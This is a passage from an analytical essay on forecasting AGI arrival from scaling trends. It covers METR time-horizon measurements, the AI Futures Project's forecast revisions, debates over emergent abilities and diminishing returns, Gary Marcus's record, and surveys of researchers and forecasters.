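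METR collected over 800 timed attempts by professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, the difficulty rating is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. The team fitted a curve for each system:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

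Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86. With that β, a system would succeed at 12% of tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in terms of human working time. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

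Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Later estimates show faster growth, and how much faster depends on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series. Poleg reports fits to METR's results for 26 models, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The January figures came from a larger set of tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The trend therefore became steeper partly because METR remeasured the same models.

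The 2025 extrapolation underestimated progress. Continuing the 207-day trend from o3 gives a horizon of about five hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, although that estimate used the newer tasks.

### Why the measurements fail above 16 hours

That 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the system completes and harder ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. As a result, a curve with a 15-hour horizon fits the data almost as well as one with a 50-hour horizon.

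In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near this ceiling. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

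According to values from METR's data file listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon, which depends less on the longest tasks, rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so this doesn't prove that reliability stalled, but anyone who cites the doubling as evidence of acceleration should also mention the 80% figure.

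The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fitted from 2023 looks faster than the underlying improvement. The easier range can't explain the growth since then, because GPT-5's time horizon was already about three hours in August 2025.

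METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks address the shortage of hard problems, but a single time horizon now obscures more variation between kinds of work.

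### A worked date, from 16 hours to a working year

Kwa and colleagues chose a task length of one working month, or 167 hours, as their threshold. They cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would necessarily surpass people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They also noted that new employees often need about a month to become useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, also extends METR's trend to a working year of 2,000 hours.

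The calculation starts at 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month (167 hours) takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Reaching a working year (2,000 hours) takes log₂(2,000/16), or about 7.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

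At a four-month doubling time, raising the threshold from a month to a year delays the date by 14 months. Keeping the threshold at a month and lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays it by about the same amount. People argue much more about the doubling time than about the threshold, perhaps because they can measure the doubling time.

Other choices matter as much. If AI must be 80% reliable, the trend starts from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026. At four months per doubling, it reaches tasks that take a person a working month in mid-2028, about a year later than in the table. The date also depends on whose times are used to measure task length. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and that AI performance matched what the contractors'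 times would predict. If AGI has to do what an experienced maintainer does in a month, the trend needs another two to four doublings, or 9 to 17 months at the same rate.

Kwa and colleagues presented their own dates as a naive extrapolation. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, and they attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work. They also noted that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, since it might complete a task of any length that people can. An exponential never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who adopts that threshold needs a faster curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

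4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

That puts an infinite horizon in August 2029, but without any shortening the horizon never becomes infinite. METR's data can't show which curve is right, because the two stay close together until near the end. Forecasts based on time horizons therefore depend mostly on the threshold, both the length of the task and the kind of work it represents.

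### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to turn time horizons into forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The project's Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The scenario combines a horizon trend with a feedback loop like Davidson's, so its date depends on when AI becomes good enough at coding to start the loop.

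The group has often changed its forecasts and has used several milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful for coding that an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is the closest of the three to AGI.

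| Forecast made in | Result |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, as the model's representative dates |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

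The December dates appear in 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press article that attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The AI Futures Project's first assessment of its own scenario put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 the group raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted, though the two grades aren't strictly comparable because the second left out some predictions about 2025. The August assessment also recorded clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened. A survey measure of public attention to AI had not moved either. Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75%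 of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

By then the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. It wrote that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

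months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the threshold and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. In this model, the date depends more on today's uplift than on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR believed these were biased downward, while Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

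The group also tried company revenue as a measure, and all three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the dates agreed, but that agreement is a weak reason for confidence. The same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

### The forecasts of November 2026

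METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, prompted the latest revision. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

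Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times faster than its historical rate, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

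Davidson's feedback loop now has some evidence behind it, and the date in these forecasts depends mostly on the present speed-up. But the evidence comes from one company and has a wide margin of error. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A speed-up at today's level of automation also doesn't show how the last and hardest parts of research will be automated. Lifland and colleagues called their analysis of why the old model had failed highly preliminary, and published it quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

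In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a different conclusion from data on how AI companies use their own systems. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI than benchmark trends imply, and finds that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. These findings are compatible with a speed-up at Anthropic, since researchers can gain a lot from AI that handles many short tasks, but they are harder to reconcile with a threshold that requires AI to do the whole job.

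Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. The November forecasts could provide one by the end of 2027, but they are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Amodei has called for the leading companies to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed him. If they do, and there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasting method was wrong or the slowdown caused the delay.

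## The case against the extrapolation

These forecasts all extrapolate a measurable quantity, such as compute, loss or time horizon, beyond the range observed so far. Sceptics argue that the quantity may not measure what matters, that its growth may stop, that each further gain costs too much, or that AGI needs abilities this growth won't produce. Some of these objections have held up much better than others.

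### Loss and ability

AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Scaling realities* that the loss that a scaling law predicts doesn't necessarily track performance. People want to know whether a model can do their accounts, and they can't tell from the loss curve when it will be able to.

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) seemed to provide striking evidence for this objection. It listed dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no progress.

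The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. An all-or-nothing score then depends on p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
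|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic ability came from how its answers were scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Two scoring rules, exact match and a form of multiple choice without partial credit, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench.

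This doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues rescored two exam benchmarks using the probability that models gave the correct answer, and still found that improvement began only once the loss fell below a threshold. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that graded scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

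Even when a task has a score that improves smoothly, a forecaster has to know how to convert it into the score that matters. This is easy for addition, because the answer has a known number of digits, but nobody knows the equivalent number for running a laboratory for a month.

More recently, researchers have tested how well compute or loss predicts benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

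Some of that irregularity probably comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues note that one reading-comprehension test showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across models with a wider range of losses. That is a good reason to be careful about calling a task unpredictable after testing only small models.

An Apple team got much better predictions by skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* *Training*, fitted accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

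−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. When fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points across twelve benchmarks.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable, but only over a short range of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes less than 17 months. The largest models in the study used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, at most 1/200 of the estimate for GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. That makes sense statistically, but it means the method has no usable data until a model has begun to acquire the ability. Forecasters often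 lack such data for the tasks that separate today's systems from AGI.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of finished models, so their results include the effects of training after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the curve from one period still held for models released in the next. On hard mathematics, newer models kept beating the curve at the same pretraining compute, presumably because developers had found better ways to train them.

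I think these results narrow the objection but don't remove it. Compute predicts scores on many familiar tests reasonably well, at least over short extrapolations. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. And no formula fitted to tests that models can partly do gives the compute needed for a task they can't do at all.

Unpredictability doesn't always support the sceptics' case, though. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later did better than chance with about the same kind of architecture and more compute.

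### Smooth trends can end

In a 2022 article that he quotes in Fortune, Gary Marcus wrote that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever" (Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). He compared them to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades before it arguably began to slow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison in late 2024.

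The comparison is fair, and there is a simple mathematical reason to take it seriously. Many things that grow exponentially at first turn out to follow a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, K:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the early growth rate and m is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The exponential that matches its early growth is g(t) = K·e^(r(t − m)). The gap between them, as a fraction of the exponential, is

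(g − f) / g = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(r(t − m))) = f / K

The gap therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached. The logistic is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below at 10%. Noise in the data easily hides differences of that size.

The warning also comes late. If the early doubling time is four months, the logistic curve takes about 14 months to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and only 13 more to reach half of it. AI measurements are often too imprecise to reveal the slowdown even at that point. Suppose the exponential trend predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the true value was 12 hours because horizons were already halfway to a ceiling. METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone couldn't have distinguished the two curves.

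Real trends can also stop more abruptly than a logistic curve. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s, when making them faster was no longer worthwhile. Computers kept improving in other ways, so the end of one trend need not end the progress people cared about.

The best reply is that the algebra gives no evidence of a ceiling either. If early data can't distinguish a logistic from an exponential, they also can't show how high any ceiling would be, and it may be well above AGI. Predictions of a specific limit have often been wrong, as with the 2020 conjecture that language models might peak at around 10²⁴ FLOP.

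In late 2024, news reports described trouble with the next generation of models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many people concluded that scaling had ended. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had long criticized scaling forecasts, but in *Is AI progress slowing down?* they called that conclusion premature. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the larger models had fallen short of their developers' expectations, the training runs had technical failures, or the developers wanted more time for fine-tuning.

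A long, smooth trend shows that whatever has been driving it hasn't run out yet. To estimate how much longer the trend will last, a forecaster has to examine the supply of money, chips, electricity, data and new methods, because fitting the past trend more carefully doesn't show when those will run out.

### Each improvement costs more

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the scaling laws hold and argues that they are bad news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, halving it requires compute to grow by a factor of

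2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

Under the scaling laws, halving a model's error takes a million times as much compute, which would take ten years to reach at fourfold growth a year. The next halving takes another million-fold increase, and Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that a third would probably be "game over". He regards the laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

He makes a similar point about OpenAI's chart of o1's results on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires several times more compute than the one before, which in computer science is usually a sign of brute force.

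Ord's arithmetic is right, but his figure of a million times more compute to halve the loss depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach under the later Chinchilla formula. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, more parameters and data can remove only 0.157 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.974, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the removable part takes about seven times more parameters and seven times more tokens, or roughly 50 times more compute.

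Halving the error takes a million times more compute, 50 times more, or an infinite amount, depending on the formula and on what counts as error. All three answers involve diminishing returns, but none of them measures how much compute a given improvement in ability requires. Forethought accepts that value may scale much better than loss. GPT-3 used about 70 times more compute than GPT-2, GPT-4 used about 70 times more than GPT-3, and both were obvious improvements. A small fall in loss can be very valuable if it means that code which would have failed now runs.

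Ord observes that better algorithms reduce the resources needed for any given level of performance, but those requirements still rise just as steeply as performance improves. This is a serious criticism of scaling as an efficient method. It matters less for predicting when AGI will arrive, because progress can remain steady as long as effective compute grows exponentially. Ord himself says that progress over time has been impressive even though progress per unit of resources has not.

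He also sees why companies would keep paying, since even an enormous training run might be a bargain if the result could do more than half of all human work. Systems that improved themselves might reach that point sooner. The inefficiency may even be a reason to expect a surprise, because humans become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. A much more efficient method therefore seems possible, and whoever finds it will have today's huge data centres to run it on.

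#### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Ord's concern about costs also applies to the methods behind much of the recent progress. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he expected "a bit of slowdown" that year, though not necessarily much. He thought developers could increase the compute for RL about tenfold before it matched the compute for pretraining, and could then afford another tenfold increase.

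If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.1, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1.1 to 2, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11. RL compute can therefore grow much faster than the total budget while it's a small part of that budget, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. According to the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more, so the period of faster growth may already be over.

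Inference has a different problem, because developers pay for it with every task. Ord suggested that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because people were using more compute on each attempt, which a chart of task length wouldn't show. Whether the cost matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that matches an expert at a hundred times the expert's wage might qualify under a definition based only on ability, but it wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence, which has to do every task more cheaply than human workers.

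Narayanan and colleagues add that extra inference helps most when there is a clear right answer that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. It does little for a translator who doesn't know the idioms of a rare language, because reasoning can't supply them.

Even checkable tasks run into trouble if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt, and tries until a checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

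p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 1%, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts ends up with a correct answer 92% of the time. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, that falls to 50%, and at 0.1% it falls to 9%. More attempts don't improve these figures, so retrying helps least on the model's hardest problems. Narayanan and colleagues found that performance in many realistic coding settings peaked after about ten attempts and then declined.

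RL partly answers this, because it raises p itself instead of relying on luck. At the end of 2024, Narayanan and colleagues expected rapid short-term gains from reasoning models. They noted that these models still did badly as agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), but thought this looked fairly easy to fix. Both judgements now look right. METR's time horizons for agents rose from under two hours in April 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

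Their expectation of uneven progress also has some support. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same pretraining compute, newer models kept improving on hard mathematics, while the best scores on four other benchmarks barely changed. I think this unevenness is the most useful part of the diminishing-returns argument. Costs haven't stopped progress, but they give developers a reason to concentrate on work that programs can score cheaply, and AGI must also do work that they can't.

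### Abilities that scaling may not supply

A sceptic can accept everything so far, including cheap compute and predictable benchmarks, and still argue that the current path will never produce some ability AGI needs. Three common candidates are continual learning, causal reasoning and long-term memory. The strength of this argument depends on the tests that would refute it, so it helps to specify them.

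**Continual learning.** An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn on the job as a new employee does. Developers can let it keep notes, give it a longer text to work from, or retrain it periodically. An LLM-based system would refute the claim that these methods aren't enough if, after several months in an unfamiliar job, it did clearly better than a fresh copy, at a practical cost and without losing skills it had before.

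One objection is that a model trained on text may learn which things occur together without learning what happens when somebody intervenes. For example, people who carry umbrellas often get wet, but taking away their umbrellas won't keep them dry. Text is full of explanations and reports of experiments, so a model may get a familiar example right by repeating what it has read. A better test would be to give the model a newly invented system in which the obvious correlation is misleading, and have it choose experiments and predict their results. Consistent success on many such systems would be strong evidence against the objection.

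**Long-term memory.** Computers store information easily, but it is harder for them to recognise, months later and without a prompt, that an old detail matters, and to notice when it is out of date. A system that did both over a long project as reliably as a competent colleague would answer the objection, even if its memory were an ordinary database attached to an LLM.

Advocates of scaling can reply that an ability models lack may still be reachable, as PaLM's success on word meanings showed. They can also say that AGI needs to get the same results as people but doesn't need to work the same way. If nightly retraining can replace continual learning, it hardly matters that people don't learn that way.

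But a compute trend doesn't guarantee that anyone will get the workaround to work. The most useful evidence would be a series of results on the same tests as compute increases. The objection weakens if larger models steadily close the gap with people, but if the gap stays the same while they get much better at everything else, it becomes the best argument against the claim that more data and compute will be enough.

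### Marcus's record since 2022

Marcus made his case early and often, so there is now a record to judge. In his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", he made the comparison with Moore's law and also argued that predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension. Sam Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun also dismissed the idea of a wall, though he now calls LLMs a dead end.

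The title was wrong as a short-term forecast. GPT-4 came out a year later, and by 2024 the best models were solving over 90% of the MATH problems. The narrower claim, that developers wouldn't reach AGI just by adding data and compute to the 2022 recipe, has been much more accurate. They haven't reached AGI that way, and they have since added RL and long chains of reasoning.

By February 2025, Marcus was saying that pure scaling had failed. He pointed out that Grok 3 still made basic errors, though Elon Musk said it had used 15 times more compute than Grok 2. He was rightly sceptical of Musk's projection that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. He also made a good guess about where progress would be fastest, predicting that inference-time compute would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate verified data, and would work poorly on open-ended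 problems.

He underestimated the size of the improvement. He described leading companies as making "mild improvements" with essentially the same recipe, but within about a year METR's estimates of the time horizon had risen from under two hours to at least 16. He also warned of a major financial correction, "possibly soon". In 2026 he was still complaining that companies planned to spend trillions on data centres, so his warning had evidently not deterred investors.

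In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus takes a remark by Altman as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture. Altman had said he would bet that researchers could still find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. But he could believe that and still expect the present approach to reach AGI more slowly.

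Marcus also lists Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun among the people who no longer back pure scaling. He is right in the narrow sense that they don't think scale is all anyone needs, but Hassabis still expects the scaling laws to continue. Narayanan and colleagues give a reason to discount such statements, whichever side they support. Sutskever had an interest in promoting scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and in playing it down once he ran a start-up with much less capital.

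Few forecasters now defend "pure scaling", which makes it easy to attack. Marcus's broader claim that AGI will need new ideas could still be right, but nobody can test it without a clear way to distinguish a new idea from an improvement to existing methods.

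## What surveyed researchers and forecasters believe

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys about scaling share Marcus's doubts. Sceptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. It drew 475 responses from the AAAI community. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Asked about AGI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve it.

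### What the 76% refers to

AAAI's question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than language models. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote the same phrase in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. News coverage often narrowed the question to language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the broader wording in the article but not in the headline. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) presents the result as doubt about "the current technology of large language models". Fortune (2025) gets the wording nearly right but cites the result in support of LeCun's remark that scaling up LLMs won't lead to human-level AI.

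Describing the question as being about LLMs alone is inaccurate, but it doesn't exaggerate the scepticism, because anyone who thinks all current approaches together will fall short must also think LLMs alone will. The phrase "scaling up" is more ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured the same models with more parameters and text. Others may have included more RL, longer reasoning and better tools, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind and much harder to rule out as a path to AGI.

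The 76% may also represent far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which concerns systems with physical bodies. If the AGI questions drew as few people as embodied AI did, about 147 people would have answered, and the 76% would be about 112 people, or 24% of the whole sample. The margin of error from random sampling would then be about seven percentage points either way, so a clear majority of those who answered would still be sceptical. But the margin doesn't account for the people who skipped the theme, and AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in discussing embodied AI.

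The survey also found support for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require AI techniques to be at least 50% symbolic, and a quarter put the minimum at 75% or more. These respondents were unusually interested in the subject, with 79% calling reasoning relevant to their own research. According to RTInsights, 84% of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI.

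"50% symbolic" is hard to interpret for a real system. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the chess program Stockfish, which combines a neural network with a search through legal moves, and a system in which an LLM turns a question into Python code and runs it. Both are partly symbolic, but there is no obvious way to give a percentage. A respondent could therefore reject neural networks alone as a route to AGI and still expect an LLM that writes and runs code to get there.

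The answers are also old, because AAAI's project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models such as o1 were new and most of the rise in METR's time horizons had not yet happened. O'Donovan and colleagues still cited the 76% in March 2026.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted this idea. Because this scepticism predates ChatGPT, the AAAI result may reflect a long-standing opinion more than a judgment of the latest models.

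### The dates that researchers and forecasters give

AI Impacts, the research group behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, has asked researchers several times when they expect human-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used a similar definition of the term. The table combines the results.

| Year of the survey | 50% chance of human-level or high-level machine intelligence | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
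|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | not reported |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved 18 years earlier. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Two large moves in the same direction are therefore a reason to suspect that researchers update too slowly, though they may have been surprised twice. But when Baobao Zhang and colleagues went back to people who had answered an earlier survey, that group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant.

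A single median also doesn't show how wide the distribution is. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s. Quoting only the 2047 median can therefore make them sound confident that AGI is decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate at predicting many kinds of events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree at some point before 2100 that AGI exists, which the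 median expert considered 80% likely.

That condition changes what the 2050 figure means. A 50% chance by 2050, given an 80% chance that it happens this century, comes to

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date with an unconditional 50% chance is later. (The calculation is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.) A requirement that most panellists agree could also delay the date, since some of them might take years to accept that a system qualifies.

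Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the site have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that include robotics.

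The gap between October 2032 and FRI's 2050 comes partly from different definitions. Metaculus decides its questions with a fixed set of tests, and a system could pass all of them without outperforming top professionals in every office job. The forecasters also differ. People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who expect little to happen may be less interested in its AGI questions.

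### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI soon

The AAAI survey results are compatible with early forecasts of AGI, because AAAI asked about a method, while respondents to the other surveys estimated a date. A researcher can answer "very unlikely" to AAAI and still expect AGI within ten years if she thinks somebody will soon find what is missing.

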